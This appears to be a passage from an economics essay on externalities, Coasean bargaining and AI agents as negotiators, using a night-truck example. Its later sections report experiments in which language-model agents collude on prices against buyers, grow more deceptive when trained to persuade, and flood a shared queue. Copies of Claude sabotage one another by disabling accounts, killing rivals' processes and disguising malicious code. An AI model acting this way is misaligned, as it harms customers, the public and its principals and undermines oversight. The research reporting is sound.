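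The households on the truck route are in a weaker position than the cafés because nobody makes them any offer. Li (2026) extends Segal's framework in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* to include an outsider whom no contract covers but who can react. For instance, a government that subsidises a domestic manufacturer may have to pay extra to ensure the manufacturer produces enough to deter a foreign competitor. An outsider's reactions can therefore make a deal more expensive for the parties, but households kept awake by the trucks have no such influence if they can't respond.

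### When better cooperation does more harm

Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm the people it excludes, and the fruit supplier example illustrates this. If the supplier could make a binding public commitment to sell only six crates, the three firms would gain 4 and their customers would lose 14.

When a deal has a side effect like truck noise, more cooperation between the parties can raise the social surplus at first and then lower it. Suppose the shipper and the carrier trust each other too little to sign any contract. If they gain enough trust for two runs a week, the social surplus rises from 0 to 4. If a reliable payment system then gives them the confidence to go to six, they gain another 16 but the households lose another 32, so the social surplus falls to −12.

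The capabilities involved are hard to sort into good and bad. Commitment makes both promises and threats credible, and understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive them. The ability to punish can keep boats from overfishing a shared fishery or cartel members from undercutting the agreed price. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a course unit for researchers, acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. *CoopEval (2026)*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, similarly warns about cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else's interests.

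Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion more than unilateral ones do. That seems plausible for the parties, since each has to agree, but it does little to protect outsiders. The contract between Alma and the roaster is a multilateral commitment that both signed willingly, and it harms Bruno.

They still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits cooperators directly and harms outsiders only as a second-order effect. But an indirect effect can be large, and the four extra truck runs cost the households twice what the parties earn from them. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This is more persuasive, at least for threats that only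 move wealth around, but it applies only to people who can answer a threat, not to those who never hear of the deal. Finally, they note that historically, larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to outcompete smaller, parasitic ones. But success against competitors is weak evidence of benefit to outsiders, since some large states grew by conquering their neighbours.

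"Widely shared" is probably the important part of their hypothesis. The roaster's scheme depends on the roaster being organised while the cafés are not. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely if customers could communicate easily, but noted that a seller might use offers with sudden deadlines to prevent them from communicating.

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) tested the effect of communication in an experiment. When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusive contracts less effective and led the seller to offer more, even though nothing the buyers said was binding. Talking protected the buyers less when the seller could offer them different terms. Exclusion was then more common, and sellers more often tried to win over one buyer at the other's expense. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo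 and Spier, 2012) reported a later experiment in which communication between the buyers and the would-be competitor also helped the buyers coordinate on letting it in.

In the café example, talk alone may not prevent the contract. Alma and Bruno can promise each other not to sign, but the roaster can offer Alma up to 12 to break her word, and competition is worth only 10 to her. Bruno can beat that offer by paying her slightly more than 2 to refuse. He would keep almost 8 of the 10 he stood to lose, Alma would have slightly more than 12, and the competitor would open. But he has to find out about the contract in time, reach Alma before she signs and have some way of holding her to the agreement.

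## Whether third parties can bargain for protection

Bruno could save the second roaster's plans by paying Alma to refuse the contract. The households on the truck route could try something similar, since at six runs a week they lose 48 while the shipper and the carrier gain only 36. The best-known argument that such payments could replace regulation is the Coase theorem, which other economists drew from Coase's 1960 paper.

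Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, separates two versions of the Coase theorem. Both apply when transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining with them and enforcing what they agree, are low enough. In the efficiency version, people will then bargain until no gains from trade remain, whoever holds the legal right at the start. In the invariance version, they will also end up with the same amount of the harmful activity, whoever starts with the right.

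For the Coase theorem to hold, bargaining must take little time or money, somebody must hold a clear right that others can buy, everyone affected must take part, and a court or something like it must enforce the result. Textbook versions also assume that people know what everyone stands to gain and lose.

### The trucks under each assignment of rights

Suppose the ten households have a right to quiet nights and bargain as one. Without a deal, no trucks run. The shipper and the carrier can buy permission for the first two runs, because each earns them more than the 8 it costs the households, but they cannot buy permission for the third. The two runs earn 20 in total, and the households receive at least 16 of that.

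Now suppose the carrier has the right to run as many trucks as it likes. Without a deal, there are six runs. Dropping the sixth costs the parties 1, and dropping the next three costs them 3, 5 and 7. The households save 8 for each run dropped, so they can pay to get down to two. The total price for dropping the four runs falls between the 16 that the parties lose and the 32 that the households save.

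| Who holds the right | Runs without a deal | Runs after bargaining | Payment | Households end with | Shipper and carrier end with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Households | 0 | 2 | 16 to 20, to the households | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Carrier | 6 | 2 | 16 to 32, from the households | −48 to −32 | 36 to 52 |

The number of trucks is the same in both rows, as the invariance version predicts, but the households are at least 32 worse off in the second. Even that result depends on the households valuing quiet equally whether buying or selling it. If they would pay 0.8 to avoid a run but require 1.5 to allow one, as in the earlier figures, there are no trucks when the households have a right to quiet and two when the carrier holds the right.

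Bargaining costs can also prevent a deal. If the carrier holds the right and the households get the lowest possible price, each pays 1.6 and saves 3.2, a net gain of 1.6. If finding the carrier, attending meetings and checking the trucks costs each household more than that, they won't bargain, and six trucks will keep running. When the households hold the right, a smaller cost is enough to prevent a deal, because the total gain from bargaining is only 4. The road then stays quiet and society loses that 4, compared with 16 if negotiation fails when the carrier holds the right. So if bargaining is likely to fail, the households' right is the safer starting point in this example.

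### Free-riding and holdout

The calculation so far treats ten households as one bargainer. Suppose instead that each household decides whether to join a group that pays the parties for fewer trucks. Bargaining is free, the members split the bill equally, and the parties accept a payment equal to their loss. A group pays to remove a run only if the removal is worth at least as much to its own members as it costs.

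| Households in the group | Runs a week |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 6 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 9 or 10 | 2 |

If all ten households join, any one of them can leave, save 1.6 and still hear only two trucks. The remaining nine then pay 1.78 each. If one of them leaves, a third truck runs, but that costs the household only 0.8, less than the 1.78 it saves. The group keeps shrinking for the same reason until two members are left, each paying 0.5 to prevent the sixth run. Neither wants to leave, because the other wouldn't pay the whole 1 alone. The road ends up with five runs and a social surplus of −5, even though bargaining costs nothing.

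An all-or-nothing contract could help. If each household pays 1.6 only when all ten pay, a household that refuses gets six trucks. But the other nine would then gain by making a new contract without it, since four fewer trucks is still worth paying 1.78 each. A household that expects this can safely refuse.

If the households hold the right, they are tempted to hold out for more. Paying each household the 1.6 it needs to accept two runs leaves 4 to spare. The last household to sign could demand that 4 too, for a total of 5.6. If two households try this, the parties can't pay them both.

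These problems grow with the number of parties. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that automate jobs and so reduce the spending that other firms depend on. Each of *N* firms harms the other *N* − 1, and Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups like this. The paper finds that bargaining between a firm and its own workers reduces automation, because severance pay makes replacing them less profitable, but the other firms have no part in those talks.

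### When no agreement is stable

Bargaining can fail with only three parties, even if negotiating costs them nothing. Aivazian and Callen gave an example with three firms in 1981, which Robson retells with two polluting factories and a group of residents. The factories have the right to pollute. If both close, the residents' well-being is 40, the highest total the three parties can reach. The table shows what each group can secure without the others' help.

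| Group | Total it can secure |
| --- | --- |
| Factory 1 alone | 3 |
| Factory 2 alone | 8 |
| Residents alone | 24 |
| Both factories, merged | 15 |
| Factory 1 and the residents | 31 |
| Factory 2 and the residents | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

A division of the 40 is stable if no person or group could get more by leaving. The set of stable divisions is called the core. A division in the core must give the two factories at least 15 between them, factory 1 and the residents at least 31, and factory 2 and the residents at least 36. These minimums add up to 82. Each party belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares of any division add up to twice 40, or 80. No division can therefore meet all three requirements, and the core is empty. If the residents hold the right to clean air, they can secure the full 40 without anyone's help, so a stable division exists and the factories close.

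The truck route has the same problem when the carrier holds the right, the households deal with the shipper and the carrier separately, and neither company is replaceable. Suppose all three agree on two runs and the households pay 16. The shipper and the carrier end up with 18 each and the households with −32. The households could do better by paying the shipper 25 to send nothing at night, which would leave the carrier with 0. The carrier would then offer the shipper the old six-run contract, giving the shipper 30 and the carrier 6. The households, now at −48, would want to propose two runs again. If the households held a right to quiet instead, they could veto any deal that excluded them, and every way of sharing the gain of 4 would be stable.

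*The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) reports Coase's reply that the 1981 example "has not led me to modify my views". Vind thought Aivazian and Callen had made a logical error. He took the theorem to be that any equilibrium of free bargaining is efficient, so if there is no equilibrium, the theorem is empty rather than false. He added that guaranteeing an equilibrium would usually require stopping pairs from making deals that hurt anyone else, which he considered unrealistic and very hard to enforce by law.

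Vind is right about the logic, but a theorem about the properties of stable agreements does little to help a household predict how many trucks it will hear, and it doesn't protect people who can't reach such an agreement.

How often this happens is less clear. Robson calculated that if all the possible values for pairs are equally likely, three-party bargaining has a stable solution five times out of six. In the factory example, reducing the merged factories' profit from 15 to 12 is enough to create one, since the three parties could then divide the 40 as 4, 8 and 28. But real conflicts aren't random draws. The truck route has an empty core because either company can stop the trucks alone and the two together earn a lot by running them, and those are ordinary conditions.

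Robson also showed that transaction costs can sometimes help. If any two-way deal in the factory example costs 2⅔ to make and a three-way deal costs 3, the incentive to break away falls just enough for a stable agreement to exist. The bargaining then uses up 3 of the 5 that the three parties could have gained by cooperating. Penalties for breaking an agreement, which Bernholz proposed in 1997, might make agreements stable at a lower cost.

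### Side payments that go wrong

Even two people with full information and enforceable promises can miss the efficient outcome, depending on how they make their offers. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied players who simultaneously promise each other payments that depend on what everyone does, and then choose their actions.

Two neighbours, Clara and David, can each put up a street lamp for 5. The first lamp is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both build, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one builds, the builder gets −1 and the other gets 4, so without promises neither builds.

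If each promises to pay the other 2 for building, both become willing to build, but Clara can gain more by changing her promise. While David's promise stands, she can instead offer him slightly more than 1 for every lamp built, whoever builds it. David then gains a little by building even if Clara doesn't, so she can leave the building to him and gain almost 3 from his lamp. Their combined gain falls from 4 to 3. David could do the same to her. Jackson and Wilkie showed that no stable pair of promises leads to both lamps, because each person can secure almost 3 and two lamps produce only 4 in total.

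They found that bargaining works in Coase's kind of case, where a steel mill harms a laundry and the laundry does nothing to the mill. The truck example is closer to this case than to the lamp example, provided the two companies act as one player and the households act as another. Efficient outcomes are also easier to support with three or more players, partly because a promise to pay several people is expensive for any one of them to cancel. But inefficient equilibria also remain, and the result does not account for groups that act together, which cause the problem on the truck route.

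Side payments can also help people harm outsiders. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two sellers who compete on price each promise to pay their rival half the monopoly profit if they undercut its price. Both then charge the monopoly price. This is "efficient" for the sellers, but Jackson and Wilkie acknowledge that this measure of efficiency leaves out the customers.

### What the other side doesn't know

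People who bargain over harm have reasons to mislead each other. If the carrier holds the right, it will exaggerate what a run is worth, and the households will play down how badly they sleep. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can fully solve this problem when each side's value is private and independent of the other's, and neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Under those conditions, rules can produce a trade in exactly the cases where it is worthwhile only if they force somebody to take part at a loss or bring in money from outside.

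For example, suppose the cost of cancelling one run is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and so is the benefit to the households. Under the best possible rules, the two sides cancel the run only if the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 2.5. On average, they lose about 16% of the possible gains.

Some deals are still possible under this result. The sixth truck run earns 1 and costs the households 8, so the two sides could find an acceptable price for cancelling it even with only a rough idea of those figures. The third run earns 7 and costs 8, so a little uncertainty or bluffing could easily prevent a deal to cancel it.

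Some field evidence comes from Denmark, where waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study by Abildtrup and colleagues in which the Coase theorem failed to hold. The study attributed this to the theorem's assumptions not being met, particularly because of strategic behaviour and unequal information.

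People often don't know their own costs and benefits at the start. Scheid and colleagues built a version of the theorem for this situation, with two players who learn over repeated rounds. In each round, an upstream player, such as a factory, chooses among several actions. Its choice affects its own reward and that of a downstream player. The rewards are partly random, and neither player knows the averages in advance.

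Without payments, an upstream player that learns what is best for itself keeps harming the downstream player, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the downstream player can offer to pay for a particular action, it can gradually learn which action to pay for and how much to offer, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

This is a real extension, but it covers only two players, harm in one direction and payments that always arrive. It also assumes that the averages stay the same over time and that the upstream player follows a "no-regret" rule, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always taken the best option on offer. A carrier that kept refusing profitable offers to drive up the price would break this rule. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) points to later work by Zuo on changing environments.

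### Parties who cannot deal with each other directly

A household may have no way to negotiate with the shipper. But it may deal with the local council, the council may have an agreement with the carrier, and the carrier has a contract with the shipper. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, asked whether a series of two-party contracts like these can replace a single agreement among all the parties.

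He showed that it can't if the chain has a gap. In his example, two technology firms would benefit if both their suppliers switched to making specialised parts, but each firm can talk only to its own supplier. Each firm and its supplier together earn 8 if both suppliers switch and 6 if neither does. But a pair earns more if its own supplier doesn't switch, whether the other supplier switches (9 instead of 8) or not (6 instead of 2), so neither supplier switches.

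Watson proved that suitable rules for making contracts can always support an efficient outcome if the network has no gaps. The contracts include guarantees about what other people will do. The council might promise the households a penalty payment if the shipper orders a third run, and protect itself with a similar promise from the carrier. Anyone who cancels a tentative contract pays a penalty, which rises over time to discourage late withdrawals. Nobody wants to withdraw first, because that sets off other cancellations and leaves whoever started them worse off.

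Watson's result depends on demanding conditions. Everyone must be able to verify what everyone else does, which is easier for truck runs than for many kinds of harm. People must also be able to revise their contracts after making a commitment, and some networks of 12 parties would need at least 11 rounds of messages. Even if these conditions are met, the result shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and people still have to coordinate on it.

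### AI agents as bargainers

Much of the work of bargaining consists of finding people, exchanging offers and checking compliance, which software may soon do very cheaply. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already collapsing these costs. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, has the most detailed proposal for using this to protect third parties. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

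In one of Krier's examples, which is similar to the night trucks, a family with an asthmatic child has an AI agent that announces a high price for diesel trucks on its street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, then either pays the neighbours or reroutes the truck. Krier imagines that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly, and that negotiations which now cost $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. He still wants the state to define rights, enforce contracts and ban catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, because he thinks nobody should be able to buy permission to create them.

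If six trucks stay on the road because of bargaining costs, having agents bargain for households could work very well. A household that stands to gain 1.6 won't spend an evening negotiating, but it might let an agent spend a few pennies doing it. Cheap agents could also find neighbours who don't know the contract exists.

Free-riding is harder to fix this way. The group of ten households shrank to two even though bargaining was free, and an agent that faithfully serves its own household has the same reason to leave the group. Agents might do better than people if they could visibly and irrevocably commit to an all-or-nothing contract, but the gain would come from the commitment, and households would have to give up the option of changing their minds.

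Krier mostly assumes that residents hold the right, so he addresses the problem of holdout. He suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same clearing price. He thinks a homeowner who inflates their figure therefore gains nothing and risks losing the deal.

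Whether the households can bargain for protection depends on how the club sets the price. Each household on the truck route needs 1.6 for two runs, and the companies can afford to pay each one up to 2. If the price has to satisfy whoever names the highest figure, a household that claims to need 1.9 raises everyone's payment to 1.9, and the companies still accept. If the club fixes the price in advance, households gain nothing by lying, but a price of 1.7 fails when one household really needs 1.8. Krier's second safeguard, a recurring fee on the price people claim, would discourage bluffing, but the family with the asthmatic child would have to pay it even if their claim were true.

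Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, are more cautious. They expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts much cheaper, and to make some previously impractical market designs usable. But they warn that the overall result can be poor even if each person is right to use an agent, partly because agents can make things worse for one another. Their example is job applications: when customised letters cost almost nothing, employers get too many to assess properly. They also note that agents can negotiate for much longer than people, because computing power limits them more than time does. This helps a household that is willing to wait for a good deal, and equally helps anyone who delays agreement to extract better terms.

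Easy bargaining could even attract new threats if the party causing the harm has the right to cause it. For example, if households are known to pay for quiet, a second carrier whose night route would barely make a profit could announce six runs just to collect money for cancelling them.

Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should hold which right. He calls this a collective choice, and would start from existing law and change it democratically. But where the law is unsettled, people may not know what they are bargaining over. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, describe such a dispute over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. By spring 2026, rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals, but AI companies also faced 97 copyright suits in the United States. News Corp reportedly got more than $250 million from OpenAI,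 while critics feared that individual creators would be left with nothing. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that creators' own AI agents negotiate for them. They want the agents supervised because they expect them to miscoordinate, fight and collude.

Experiments with current kinds of agents show that being able to talk isn't enough for them to bargain successfully. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent one good and made it want another. With only barter available, fewer than half of the attempted trades succeeded once there were 8 to 12 agents. A central planner helped slightly, and all the trades succeeded when the researchers added money and a central exchange. An exchange suits goods that one person can buy alone, but nobody on the truck route can buy quiet without also giving it to the neighbours. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which let agents write and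 negotiate their own contracts, found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and ten households facing two freight companies are in such a setting.

The quality of the agents also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automated bargaining can repeat systematic errors across many transactions as easily as it can spread gains. Anthropic measured the effect of unequal agents in Project Deal, its market for 69 employees. In the run with 186 deals, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two of the three other runs, held in parallel, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

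People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average and buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 11 preferred their results from the run with the weaker model.

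These were volunteers selling their own belongings to colleagues, not strangers trying to stop a company from harming them, and a freight company would have much more money at stake. Krier suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent, but a basic agent may not be enough against a better one. When the carrier holds the right, any payment from 16 to 32 reduces the trucks to two. If a weak agent settled at 30 where a stronger one would have paid 18, the households would pay 12 more for an equally quiet road, and they might well think the deal was fair.

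## What AI agents have done to third parties

Software that might bargain for a household can also set prices or write advertisements for a company. Most evidence of how this affects third parties comes from simulated markets. These simulations leave out much of what happens in real markets, but researchers can use them to calculate what sellers would have charged if they had competed, and therefore how much buyers lost.

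### Sellers' agents and their customers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight AI agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they colluded. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

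The first result is an ordinary cartel. The second is harder to interpret, because competition also produces matching prices. Sellers with the same costs can undercut one another until they all charge about 10, which is ideal for buyers. Matching harms buyers only if the shared price is well above that. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but gives neither the prices nor the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how much the buyers lost.

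In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured the losses. Four sellers, each run by a language model, set prices at the same time each round. Each unit cost them 1 to supply. Each agent could see all four prices and its own sales and profits for the last 20 rounds, along with a short plan and a short lesson it had written for itself. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how demand responded to price. Lee used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

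The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| Sellers | Average price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
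| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Compared with competition, the sellers in the Claude markets gained 0.38 in total and their buyers lost 0.52. The buyers lost more than the sellers gained, as with the petrol stations.

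The GPT markets failed differently. Prices drifted far above the monopoly level and did not settle in any of the 20 runs. Many buyers bought nothing, so buyers lost 0.73 and sellers also lost 0.07. It would be odd to call this a deal, since nobody gained. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 Gemini markets. The price stuck at 3.00, which the agents described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

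### How prices rise without an agreement or a threat

The textbook account of tacit collusion relies on a threat, even if nobody states it. Suppose all four of Lee's sellers charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each per round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the others responded by competing, each seller would earn only 0.08 per round. Two such rounds would cost the undercutter 0.24, more than it gained, so sellers who expect this response keep charging 2.05.

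Simple learning programs can reach the same arrangement by trial and error. According to Lee, Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with two competing sellers. Their programs kept a running score for each price and gradually favoured the prices that had earned the most. Prices rose above the competitive level, and the programs learned to punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price.

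Prices can also rise without punishment. Suppose the two petrol stations use software that records how much the station has earned at each price and chooses the price with the higher average. As before, each station earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one undercuts, it earns 4 and the other earns 0.

1. Both stations charge the low price for a week, and each program records 1.
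2. Both try the high price in the same week, perhaps because they run the same software on the same schedule. Each program records 3.
3. Each program now has an average of 3 for the high price and 1 for the low one, so it keeps the high price.
4. Nine weeks after the rise, one station tries the low price alone and earns 4. Its average for the low price goes up to 2.5, which is still below 3, so it returns to the high price.
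5. The other station earned nothing that week, but its average for the high price is still 2.7, so it doesn't change either.

Neither program has made a threat or modelled the other station. The high price lasts because half the evidence about the low price comes from a week when both stations charged it. Three separate weeks of undercutting would raise the first station's average for the low price to 3.25 and end the arrangement, which therefore depends on experiments being rare. A program that also calculated what it would have earned at the other price would find that the low price earns more whatever the rival charges, and would switch to it at once.

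Lee cites research on both points. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that outcomes that look like collusion can result from too little experimentation. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether the programs learn from prices they didn't charge. Some researchers therefore doubt that "collusion" is the right word. The drivers lose 5 either way, but the remedy may differ. If there is no agreement to break up, an authority might do better to examine how the software learns.

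Lee's language models kept prices high in yet another way, by starting high and later rarely changing their prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. These were guesses, because the agents knew nothing about demand. For about 30 rounds they cut their prices in response to one another. After that, Gemini agents changed their price in only 8% of rounds and Claude agents in 3%, so prices stayed about where the cuts had left them.

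Fear of retaliation doesn't seem to explain this well. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents cut their own price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. A seller could usually have undercut the others without an immediate response, and it would have made much more money at a price of 2.05. These figures don't count retaliation that came several rounds later, and an agent may fear a price war that never comes. Even so, the agents' behaviour looks more like inertia than strategy.

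The agents' notes are poor evidence of whether they colluded. DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion more often than any others, in 34% of their notes, yet they charged much lower prices than Claude or Gemini agents when all four sellers used the same model. In half of the DeepSeek markets, the price settled near the competitive level, and the agents called that tacit collusion too.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Lee describes, had language models run two firms that could each sell two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This saves on costs but leaves buyers with a single seller of each product. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites Affonso (2026) on another possibility, that online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of consumers'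 own AI shopping agents.

### Markets with several different models

If agents collude because they reason in similar ways, mixing different models might protect buyers. Lee tested this in markets that combined two models and in markets where each of the four sellers used a different model. On average, sellers in these mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 40% when all four used the same model, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

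Mixtures varied widely around the average. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, more than either model did on its own. When all four sellers were different, the figure was 2%, and buyers did almost as well as under competition. With only 20 runs per market and seven mixtures to compare, most of the individual effects are statistically weak. The fall in collusion when all four sellers were different is the best supported.

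Buyers were 0.29 worse off in a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents than in one with four DeepSeek agents. The Gemini agents' high opening price seems to have kept prices high across the market, but the DeepSeek agents gained more from it. They charged 1.79 on average, compared with 1.85 for the Gemini agents, and took some of the Gemini agents' customers. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the gain available to each cartel member and the Gemini sellers 59%, so the firm whose software keeps prices high may not be the one that benefits most.

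### Agents that have instructions only to make money

All the pricing experiments so far that reported numbers used agents whose only goal was profit. Lee prompted each agent to maximise its firm's cumulative profit over the long run. The prompt didn't mention rivals' strategies or coordination, and it gave the agents no reason to care about customers or competition law. Anthropic's agents were also maximising their own profits.

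Lee adapted the prompt from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which Fish and colleagues brought language models into this line of research. As Lee recounts it, they placed GPT-4 agents in a market with two sellers for 300 rounds. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents anything about coordinating. The size of the increase depended on innocuous-looking wording in the prompt, and the agents' written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars.

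Under a profit-only prompt, losses to outsiders do not reduce the parties' gains, which is one of the premises behind the night-truck contract. The experiments show that these models can harm buyers under such a prompt without further encouragement, but not whether a deployed agent would ignore its customers if its instructions left open whether to consider them, or if they told it to obey competition law.

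The prompt is plausible, since a company presumably wants a pricing tool to increase its profit. But a company might also set price limits, have someone review the results, or worry about regulators and angry customers. Real markets also have new competitors and changing costs, which could disrupt a price that has stayed the same for 150 rounds. Lee used small models that did little or no reasoning. Larger models might be better both at recognising collusion as a problem and at colluding.

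Some evidence from real markets concerns older kinds of pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Lee, studied German petrol stations in areas with just two competitors. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had merely helped each station predict demand, a station should have benefited from adopting it alone. The pattern fits reduced competition better, although it doesn't show which of the possible mechanisms was responsible.

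### Competing for an audience

Collusion between sellers harms buyers, but competition can also lead agents to cause harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, then said what they thought of the messages and each chose a favorite. The winning messages became training examples. In a second version of the training, which did slightly better on average, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would think.

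Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and their instructions told them to be truthful. But if messages with invented details win slightly more often than accurate ones, this kind of training will make invented details more common. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

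The table shows the results of the second training method. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained self exceeded 50%. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were deceptive, and El and Zou checked its accuracy against human judgements.

| Task | Model | Gain from training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
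| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen on social media, but more than 95% of its posts still contained no detected disinformation. For a politician who sends millions of messages, an increase of even one or two percentage points would add many false claims.

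It is less clear that success required more deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's abstract can also mislead because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training.

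El and Zou checked one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans. The test didn't measure whether anyone came to believe something false or bought something they regretted.

A deceived customer has no part in the arrangement that produces the false claims, which is between the company and whoever trains its model, even though the customer is a party to the sale. In an election, the harm can also reach people who never read the messages, because whoever wins will govern them too.

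### Other users of a shared system

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles overfishing more than collusion, because the agents that clog the system also suffer from it. If the system had other users, they would suffer too, even if their software made requests only occasionally. The ratio probably exaggerates the harm, since many of the requests must have been repeated attempts to submit the same jobs. Anthropic also reports the figures for only one run and doesn't say how many jobs a well-managed queue would have completed.

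Anthropic thinks this happened because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 of them started working together on a computer game, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Some people facing a slow queue would probably give up or come back later, which would shorten the queue. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different instructions and come from different developers.

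### When agents settle a dispute without their principals

The clearest case of agents giving up their principals' goals comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

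With every model, the agents soon began treating one another as deliberately obstructive and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some disguised malicious code as another agent's. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted.

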